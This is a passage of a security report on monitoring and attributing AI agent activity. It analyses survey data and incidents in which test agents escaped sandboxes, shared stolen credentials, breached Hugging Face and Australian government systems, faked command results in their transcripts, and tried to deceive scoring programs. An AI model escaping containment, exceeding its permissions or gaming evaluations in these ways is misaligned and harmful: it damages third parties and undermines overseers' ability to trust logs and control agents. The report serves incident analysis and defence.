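Sophos agrees that some rules need tuning. It had already adjusted a rule more than five years old that looked for disguised commands, because agents happen to format their commands in a similar way. But it wants other rules to keep firing, including those against decrypting browser credentials, listing stored passwords and writing to the Windows startup folder, because these acts are risky whoever performs them. For example, an agent might accidentally leave a browser password in a temporary file, where a thief could find and use it.

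Intezer and Sophos disagree less than it seems, partly because they count different things. Intezer is concerned with alerts that take up an analyst's time. Many of Sophos's rules block the action, which protects the machine even if nobody reads the alert. A SOC can therefore keep the block and lower the severity of the accompanying alert. This causes the developer some inconvenience but takes up almost none of the analyst's time.

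Agents that run without permission prompts are difficult to handle because, according to Fishbein, they are both the main exposure and the largest source of false positives. A SOC that ignored alerts from approved agents to reduce false positives would also hide the exposure, so Sophos's caution on this point seems right.

Elastic agrees with Sophos, citing a case from July 2026. On a developer's Mac, Claude Code had been running with options that reduce permission prompts. Programs it started sent a password to a temporary web address, collected spending figures, opened a tunnel to a service on the laptop and installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running after a restart. The records could mean that a developer wanted to reach a private dashboard from elsewhere, or they could mean something more serious, and Elastic doesn't claim to know which. It advises analysts to write down both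 explanations when the evidence supports both, and not to close such alerts automatically just because the parent process is a trusted agent.

### Attacks that raise no alert

Alert data can show how much of a SOC's queue comes from agents and which rules the agents trigger. Neither Intezer nor Sophos reports how many agent sessions triggered no alert, so their data can't show how likely a given session is to trigger one. The data also exclude any attack that no rule detected.

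Some harmful activity is unlikely to trigger a rule. Endpoint software rarely detects staff connecting AI apps to company accounts or pasting documents into them, so Fishbein calls this activity the "quiet half" of AI adoption. An agent that deletes firewall logs with permissions it legitimately holds may look like it is doing routine maintenance. Low alert counts are therefore weak evidence that such activity is rare.

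A company could look for missed attacks by checking a random sample of sessions that raised no alert, but the sample would have to be very large. If one session in 10,000 involved an intrusion, a sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 sessions. That is about three days of activity at Uber, where Li and colleagues counted more than 10,000 sessions a day, and too many for people to read. It would be more practical to have testers carry out known attacks through an agent and count how many raise an alert, though this gives a detection rate only for those attacks.

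### Whether organisations can list and trace their agents

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a not-for-profit industry body, published several vendor-sponsored surveys on these questions in 2026. The table gives the main answers in the CSA's wording, because the published summaries don't include the full questionnaires.

| Sponsor | Responses | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata Identity | 285, September to October 2025 | Maintain a real-time registry or inventory of agents | 21% |
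| Strata Identity | 285, September to October 2025 | Can reliably trace agent actions to a human or system across all environments | 28% |
| Aembit | 228, January 2026 | Can't clearly distinguish between human and agent activity | 68% |
| Token Security | 418, January 2026 | Discovered previously unknown agents in the past year | 82% |
| Zenity | 445, published 2026 | Had a security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |

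In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 21% of organisations had records of their agents that they updated in real time and another 32% had records that they updated less often, so about half had some kind of list. An older list can help an analyst find the owner of a long-running agent, but it won't include a script that someone wrote this morning.

Tracing was similarly patchy. Besides the 28% who could trace actions everywhere, 46% could do so in some environments, 9% couldn't do so at all and 16% weren't sure. Only 19% had neither end-to-end session tracing nor context-aware audit logging, and 17% were unsure, which implies that about 64% had at least one. Many organisations therefore have some logging, but not enough to cover every agent. The tracing figures may also overstate how well organisations can attribute actions, because tracing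 an action to "a human or system" could mean finding only a shared service account. In the same survey, 84% doubted that they could pass a compliance audit focused on agent behaviour or access controls (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

The most quoted finding, from the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), is that 68% of respondents can't distinguish agents from people. But Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that these respondents couldn't "very clearly" distinguish the two. If "very clearly" was the top answer on a scale, the 68% may include organisations that can usually tell but sometimes can't.

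In the same survey, 52% of organisations gave agents an application or workload identity, 43% used shared or generic accounts, 36% gave agents their own dedicated identity and 31% let them act under a person's identity, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). The shares add up to more than 100% because many organisations did more than one of these. An analyst at such an organisation may be able to identify one agent from its account but not another. Only 18% relied on the agent's own permissions when deciding what it may access, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026).

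In a survey for Token Security, 82% of enterprises had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The announcement's headline is that 82% have unknown agents, but the discovered agents are no longer unknown, and an organisation that searches well will discover more of them than one that never looks. In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence in their ability to see their agents, so at least half of the respondents (68 + 82 − 100 = 50) were confident and had also discovered unknown agents within the year.

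In Token's survey, 65% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year, compared with 47% in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Zenity, which had 445 IT and security professionals as respondents, according to Zenity (2026). Chance alone is very unlikely to explain an 18-point gap with samples of this size. The surveys probably reached different kinds of organisation, or their respondents understood "incident" differently. No respondent in Token's survey reported an incident without material business impact, which suggests that people counted only incidents that did damage, or that the question's wording led them to report damage.

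Token and Aembit both paid for their surveys and helped write the questions, while CSA staff analysed the answers. Each survey's headline is about a problem its sponsor sells a product for: undiscovered agents for Token, which sells software that discovers them, and confused identities for Aembit, which sells identity management for agents. Neither announcement describes how the CSA recruited respondents, so the percentages may not hold for organisations in general.

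Scans of machines avoid some of these problems. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Some of these servers were missing from the central inventory. Asking staff is unlikely to fill the gap. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people, also cited by Canale and Soulis, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI.

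### What agent developers disclose

The quality of an organisation's logs depends partly on what its agents can provide. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a project led by academic researchers, documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It draws on public material and correspondence with developers.

Ten of the 30 agents gave detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning. Six gave summaries of their reasoning but no detailed records of tool use. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Twelve agents had no usage monitoring, or only warned users who had reached a usage limit.

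The ten agents with detailed traces may support good logging, but a SOC can't necessarily collect a trace shown on a user's screen, and the index doesn't assess whether anyone could alter it. An organisation would still have to check whether it can export the records and store them where the agent can't access them.

Websites have even less information for identifying the agents that visit them. Seven of the 30 agents had published stable names and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, which lets a website check that a request came from that agent.

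Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so they may have missed undocumented features, and they therefore distinguish "none found" from confirmed absence. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out tools that only write code and agents that companies build for themselves, which makes it less useful to a SOC whose alerts come mostly from developers' laptops.

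### What government figures add

The UK government's annual survey is a useful check on the vendors' findings, because it aims to represent ordinary organisations and no vendor sponsored it. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), for which Ipsos questioned businesses and charities between August and December 2025, found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. By contrast, 85% of organisations in the Aembit survey already had agents in production.

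Much of this difference comes from who answered the surveys. The UK figures include very small firms, while the CSA's respondents were IT and security professionals, who are more likely to work at organisations with a lot of technology. The CSA surveys may describe organisations with a SOC reasonably well, but they greatly overstate how common agents are among businesses as a whole.

In the UK, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of those had cyber security practices to manage the risks of AI, or about 7% of all businesses. The share is probably higher among businesses already using AI, since those only considering it have little reason to have such practices yet. The figures cover AI of any kind, so they don't show how many businesses log what agents do.

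Basic monitoring was uncommon too. Only 30% of businesses monitored their users' activity, and 25% had a formal incident response plan, though 76% of large businesses had one. A firm that doesn't monitor user activity is unlikely to have good records of an agent that runs under a user's account. DSIT and the Home Office warn that their breach figures include only what organisations identified and were willing to report, so a firm that missed its breaches because it had no monitoring may be counted as having had none.

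## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Intezer's alert data include no confirmed break-in by an organisation's own agent. The best-documented break-in of this kind started at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents took credentials, private data and source code from Hugging Face. Hugging Face worked out that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not learn whose agent it was until July 20. OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved on its own network, but it also did not learn until July 20 that they had attacked another company.

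The main account is the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), in which OpenAI describes the conduct of its own agents and staff. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, reconstructed what the agents did. Their remit did not include OpenAI's handling of the early alerts.

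The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in isolated environments (sandboxes) without direct internet access. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran. They found ways to reach the internet through it and to leave each other messages on it. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat.

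| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory | |
| June 27 | Staff trace a port-sweep alert to an evaluation and let it run | |
| July 5 | Staff find the administrator-level compromise | |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume | |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | |
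| July 11 | | Agents obtain production credentials and run commands |
| July 13 | | Staff cut off the agents' access |
| July 16 | | The company discloses an attack by an unknown agent |
| July 17 | Staff ask Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data is affected | |
| July 19 | A new alert leads staff to stop ExploitGym | |
| July 20 | Staff ask for stolen credentials to be replaced | Staff reply that they have already replaced two |
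| July 21 | The company says its agents were responsible | |

### One credential for many agents

OpenAI gave many research workloads the same Artifactory credential because they needed it only to download packages, so a request in Artifactory's log could have come from any of those workloads. OpenAI lists insufficient attribution of models' network actions among the risks its controls were supposed to address, but the shared credential made attribution harder.

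On June 26, the agents combined the credential with a flaw in Artifactory to obtain administrator rights, then created two administrator accounts, "karchive7dee-admin" and "minizfe78". Anything done later through those accounts would appear in the log under a name an agent had made up.

After finding the compromise in July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. This closed one route but didn't make every request attributable. OpenAI says agents obtained anonymous access tokens from the rebuilt server and later read parts of its cache without logging in. Investigators can learn even less from an anonymous request than from one made with a shared credential.

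The agents also passed access to one another. On July 11, one posted a Hugging Face production credential on the message board, and an agent in a separate evaluation used it. On July 19, agents running a different model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in the cache. They used it to forge an administrator credential, which Artifactory accepted as genuine. A delegation chain would not have shown these handovers, because no agent had assigned the others a task on OpenAI's authority. An investigator can attribute the whole intrusion to OpenAI, but not to any single run.

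### Why "it is our agent" was not enough

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic check of which network services respond. Intruders often do this when they start exploring a network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the evaluation was using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

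Responders correctly traced the alert to a test of hacking ability, but their own findings suggested that the activity wasn't authorised. The task was to attack one assigned piece of software. The package server wasn't that target, and agents in separate runs weren't supposed to communicate. OpenAI doesn't give the reasons for the advice, but it may have been that such tests are bound to set off security alerts, so the test seemed to explain this one.

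Responders still needed to find out what else the agents had reached. By then, agents had held administrator rights over Artifactory since the previous evening, and its user list probably contained two accounts that no employee had created. Responders found an unauthorised account only on July 5. They would presumably have kept looking if they had been unable to trace the port sweep to anyone. Knowing that the agent was OpenAI's own made the activity seem less urgent, but it did not reduce the damage the agents could do.

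The June findings also didn't reach the leaders responsible for detection and response. OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6, they didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Responders had identified a board in June, and another team had seen one in late May. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

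OpenAI discovered the compromise because the agents made so many requests that Artifactory stopped working late on July 4. While restoring it, responders found the unauthorised account and scripts that let the agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline, kept its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. An agent reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about three hours after the start of the earliest July transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed. OpenAI had fixed the route the agents had used in June, but the agents still had impossible tasks and could still probe a package server.

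Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that carried out the attack started after the July 7 restart, and OpenAI had paused cyber evaluations for only about two days even after a full administrator compromise was discovered. Stopping the run would, however, have denied the agents in that run up to eight more days of control over Artifactory, during which they shared commands and credentials. A thorough investigation in June might also have given OpenAI a reason to keep the evaluations paused for longer.

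### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses language models to sort its security data, and that correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. According to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the system correlated the signals but didn't alert the on-call team. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off access on the Monday. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the agents' early probes were each too minor to escalate.

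In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face correctly said that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, apparently using a harness built for security research. It didn't know which model the agent used, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both suggestions imply an operator who wanted to attack. The log showed what the agent did, but not that its operator had given it a test and hadn't asked it to attack anyone.

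Hugging Face's records did contain some clues. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a similar test. Wijk and colleagues report that on July 10, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Neither clue was conclusive. Many people might want the answers to a well-known test, and OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its servers had ordinary reasons to connect. The agents had also used real Hugging Face users' credentials, so an account name could point to an innocent person.

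### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

On July 27, Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Passages that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* explain where the evidence came from. The agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to run commands. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from this sandbox and matched the shell commands and test submissions in them to its own platform's records.

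The result covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130, which add up to 17,613. About 44% of the actions happened on July 11, an average of roughly five a minute. The total is a minimum because it includes only recoverable actions. The sandbox's logs wouldn't necessarily show the requests that the agents sent through Artifactory and a website screenshot service.

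Grouping the actions into clusters of about three on average made them easier to review, but at five minutes per cluster, an analyst would still need about 520 hours. Hugging Face used language models instead and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem with OpenAI's filters until OpenAI switched them off for the review. SANS says the event log was also full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software.

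The two companies' reconstructions don't fully agree. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face dates the first recovered command with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox to 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI puts the first execution of any code in the Modal customer's sandbox at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. The companies may define these events differently, or OpenAI may have no record of the earlier commands. Either way, someone relying on OpenAI's timeline alone could start the search several hours too late.

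### How the two investigations met

OpenAI didn't yet suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure. It made contact as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when the monitoring tool detected unusual calls to identity services from accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders traced the calls to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI says this activity, an attack on its own infrastructure, wasn't part of the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. It found the link to that breach while investigating a different problem.

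During that investigation, responders found that agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 20, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to its own incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment when OpenAI found out it was responsible.

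The two credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because Hugging Face had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution. But its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. An unrelated attacker would have been very unlikely to match all three. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first found the server name, or whether the name obviously belonged to OpenAI. If Hugging Face already had the name on July 17, the two companies had enough evidence between them to make the connection when they were in contact that day.

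| From | To July 20 |
|---|---|
| June 27, port-sweep alert | 23 days |
| July 11, start of the compromise | 9 days |
| July 13, access cut off | 7 days |
| July 16, public disclosure | 4 days |
| July 19, second alert | 1 day |

Attribution took nine days from the start of the compromise. The 23 days are the time from a warning about OpenAI's agents to the discovery that its agents had attacked another company. They are not a time to attribution, because OpenAI had attributed the June activity correctly.

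For five days, from Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16 to OpenAI's on July 21, the public knew about the attack but not who was responsible. Schneier says that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the attack would have caused an international crisis. Wrongly blaming a foreign company during those five days could have had similar consequences.

### Records kept on purpose and records left by chance

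Investigators had two kinds of record: those that someone had kept deliberately and those that happened to survive.

| Record | How it survived | Could the agents have altered it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluation transcripts | By design | Partly, since they faked some command results |
| OpenAI's security alerts | By design | No reported changes, but they obtained credentials for the tool's sensors |
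| Storage from the first Artifactory server | By design, from July 5 | Yes, before OpenAI took it offline |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | By design | No reported changes, but they gained administrator rights on parts of the platform |
| Messages in the rebuilt Artifactory's cache | By luck | Probably, by July 19 |
| Command logs on the Modal customer's sandbox | By luck | Probably, since they controlled the sandbox |
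| Files in the Organization 1 account | By luck | Yes, they had put them there |

The investigations depended on records that had survived by luck and that nobody had set up for that purpose. The Organization 1 files led to the attribution, Hugging Face based its reconstruction on the sandbox logs, and Wijk and colleagues learned from the messages how the agents had worked together.

The agents also had little reason to destroy the records. Wijk and colleagues found that they were mostly trying to deceive the program that scored their tests, not human investigators. A criminal using the same methods would have had a strong reason to empty the storage account and erase the sandbox logs. Without those records, Hugging Face might have known that credentials were missing but been unable to reconstruct most of what happened.

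OpenAI copied the messages from Artifactory on July 20, a day after agents regained administrator rights over the server. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but they can't rule it out. An outside checkpoint of the messages from July 13 would have let them test this. On July 19, agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but agents that could disable the sensors might have prevented the next alert.

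### How outsiders reconstructed the agents' behaviour

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them copies of about 1.2 million message-board entries and roughly 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. Most entries were fragments of larger files, and reassembling them produced more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts contained the agents' actions and their chains of thought, the text a model generates as it works towards an answer.

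The reviewers matched messages to the runs that wrote and read them, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. Some agents coordinated the others and gave out assignments. The agents chose their own names, which confused the reviewers. The reviewers first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

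OpenAI and the reviewers disagree somewhat about the motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find solutions to their tests online. Wijk and colleagues say the agents could already work out the secret codes they had to submit as proof of success, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had assumed the scoring program would also read their transcripts to check how they got the codes. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so submitting the codes would have been enough.

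The reviewers could infer these motives only because they had the chains of thought, which is a reason to include reasoning text in agent logs even though it is the model's own account. OpenAI also found that its models wrote very explicitly there about trying to deceive the scoring program. But one agent speculated that its thoughts might not be logged, and agents might be less candid if they expected investigators to read their reasoning.

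The incomplete data limit these findings:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- They traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, however, and they estimate that they had a little over 90% of that activity.
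- A large group of agents stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The reviewers don't know why, though they suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs.

There was also too much material for the reviewers to read themselves. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, analyse it, and they spot-checked the model's work. The model made mistakes, including inventing differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

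### Transcripts that recorded commands that never ran

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain command results that the agents had faked. These agents had replaced part of the software that ran their commands, so they could appear to run one command while running another. In one test, the transcript shows a command to print "REAL" followed by the result "SPOOFTEST".

A signature on the transcript wouldn't have revealed this kind of deception, because the harness correctly recorded the command it sent and the answer it received, while the agent controlled what happened in between. An operating-system record that the agent couldn't alter might have exposed the mismatch.

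All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed the agents preparing them. The reviewers accept that they might have missed subtler ones. Some agents tried to delete earlier parts of a transcript, but the reviewers found no attempt that succeeded.

OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs or monitors ultimately read. This seems inconsistent with the altered results in 7% of the transcripts it gave the reviewers. OpenAI may mean that its monitors could still see what the agents were doing, or it may mean a different set of logs. It doesn't explain the difference, although it says the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

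### How independent the outside review was

METR took no payment beyond the credits. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they indicate otherwise. They acknowledge making some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objects to OpenAI's terms and wants investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

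The limits on the review's subject matter mattered more for attribution. The review covered the period from June 26, which included the port-sweep alert, but excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt on July 6. They can support OpenAI's account of what its agents did in July, but not of what its staff knew in June.

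### What one case can show

The case shows that a company can correctly identify its own agent and still miss a serious compromise. It also shows in detail how this happened, from the shared credential to the decision to resume testing. An alert is therefore not always safe to close once its source is confirmed to be an approved agent.

This case doesn't provide a useful estimate of how often agents join attacks, because these agents recruited one another through the same message board and so didn't decide independently. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined the attack. That is at most 3.5% if the total was at least 20,000, but without the board there might have been no attack.

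The conditions were unusual too. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In OpenAI's own later experiments, some of which it calls preliminary, agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the harness and instructions it gives customers. This is a reason not to apply the 3.5% to an office coding assistant. The attribution failures depended much less on these conditions. Many ordinary organisations also let agents share accounts, and any on-call analyst could wrongly close an alert after recognising the company's own agent.

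Counting published incidents doesn't give a rate either, because a rate also requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. METR has documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes the attack as among the first of a small number of documented autonomous attacks. There may be others that nobody has traced to an agent, as nearly happened here.

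OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI did receive an alert two weeks before the breach and let the evaluation continue, so its later commitments include rules on when staff must pause an agent.

OpenAI's admission about June 27 is more credible because it reflects badly on the company, which has reason to present its conduct favourably. But its account of that decision is only a few sentences long and leaves out who received the advice, what the staff had checked and whether anyone disagreed. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but doesn't say whether the June 27 decision was among them.

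## Other incidents in which attribution was late or the record failed

About three weeks before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, another of its agents broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI took 54 days to notice and another 29 to tell the government. Tracing the Hugging Face attack took only nine days. The table gives the time from each action to when someone correctly identified who was responsible.

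| Case | Date of the action | Who noticed | Record that settled it | Time to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, an agent in training | Unknown, 2025 or earlier | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Firewall times matched with training logs | Unknown |
| Replit database deletion | July 2025 | The user | The database and the agent's admission | Unknown, probably short |
| GTG-1002, attackers using Claude | Start unknown, under way by September 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic's records of the accounts | Unknown |
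| Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown, probably test transcripts | Unknown, at most four months |
| Gemini intrusions | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Medicare statistics portal | June 18, 2026 | OpenAI | Records of training and evaluation runs | 54 days |
| Hugging Face | From July 11, 2026 | Hugging Face | Stolen credentials in an outside account | 9 days |

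Five of the seven times are unknown, so an average would mean little. Most of the companies involved haven't published when the action began, when they traced it, or both.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Such tasks train models to answer questions from published statistics, according to the company statement relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

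The agent first tried to get unpublished data from another health agency and failed. It then targeted a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal's public reporting page let anyone run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent ran commands, read internal files and copied statistics that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

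Emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day, show where the time went. The break-in happened at about 4 or 5 am on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, Australian time, after a review that spanned billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on September 10, 83 days after the break-in. (Counting from June 18 to September 10 gives 84, but that pairs an American date with an Australian one.)

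The email went to a public inbox for security tip-offs. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email about 35 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening.

OpenAI's own systems recorded the run, so it had the evidence from the first day. It started searching old runs only after the Hugging Face attack, so the 54-day delay depended mostly on when that search began. The review now goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If the agent had broken in during that month, a search in August would have found the break-in nine months late.

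Services Australia apparently noticed nothing until the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also said the agent had kept looking for a way around repeated refusals, the Ukrainian news site BZH Life (2026) reports. Repeated refusals can be a warning sign, but a public website refuses many requests for ordinary reasons. Because the agent used no account, the portal's log can't have held a user name linking it to OpenAI.

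The first account the agency received was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. On September 18, a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this and described the incident as low impact. Ten days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a fuller account that listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia's staff were sensible to keep checking their own logs against the notification, because an agency that accepted the email might have left stolen credentials in use for another 18 days.

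OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The credentials error is consistent with his view, since waiting for a complete account would have left the portal exposed for longer. But the recipient of an early notice can take "no evidence" to mean only that the search so far has found none.

The same review found activity at three other Australian agencies, and these cases show how hard it can be to judge an action after tracing it:

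- At the Victorian health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and settings. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this was meant to be accessible.
- At the crime statistics office of New South Wales, a public mapping tool supplied the credentials that the model used. The system returned settings, job records and logs along with website data.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get past access controls failed, and the material that agents downloaded appears to have been public.

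In the last of these cases, the agents also used other companies' browsing and download services. A website visited through such a service would normally record the service's address, so its log could point to the wrong company. OpenAI's record of the run would still include the agent's requests.

Kwon said that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and that this allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Infobae doesn't say whether the 48 hours ran from the access or from the alarm. Either would be much faster than in June, when OpenAI took 29 days to send an email about something it already knew.

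### Intrusions during tests at Anthropic and Google

On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches dated back to April and involved three models. One of them, Mythos 5, had produced a malicious software package that was on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code, and ran on 15 systems. The owners of those systems could probably have found the package, but they couldn't necessarily have traced it to a test at Anthropic from its name and publisher.

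The earliest breach happened in April, between 91 and 120 days before the disclosure. Attribution took at most that long, and Anthropic may have identified the breach well before disclosing it. Infobae reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. If that review also uncovered the three breaches, Anthropic, like OpenAI, had held the evidence for months before searching it.

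Less is known about the Google incident. Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies in May 2026 during a cyber security test, according to BZH Life, and Google confirmed the intrusions in September. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, says that Gemini guessed login credentials. A correct guess is hard for the victim's investigators to spot because the log shows a successful login under a real user's name. Failed guesses just before it would be a clue, if the system recorded them.

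BZH Life describes the Gemini case as the first known instance of a model leaving a controlled test and breaking into real systems. That claim is doubtful because Anthropic's breaches began a month earlier. Someone may also find an even older break-in when reviewing transcripts.

### Matching firewall alerts with ROME's training logs

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba received a security alarm and did not at first know that its own agent had caused it. The team was training the agent, called ROME, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power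 to earn digital money.

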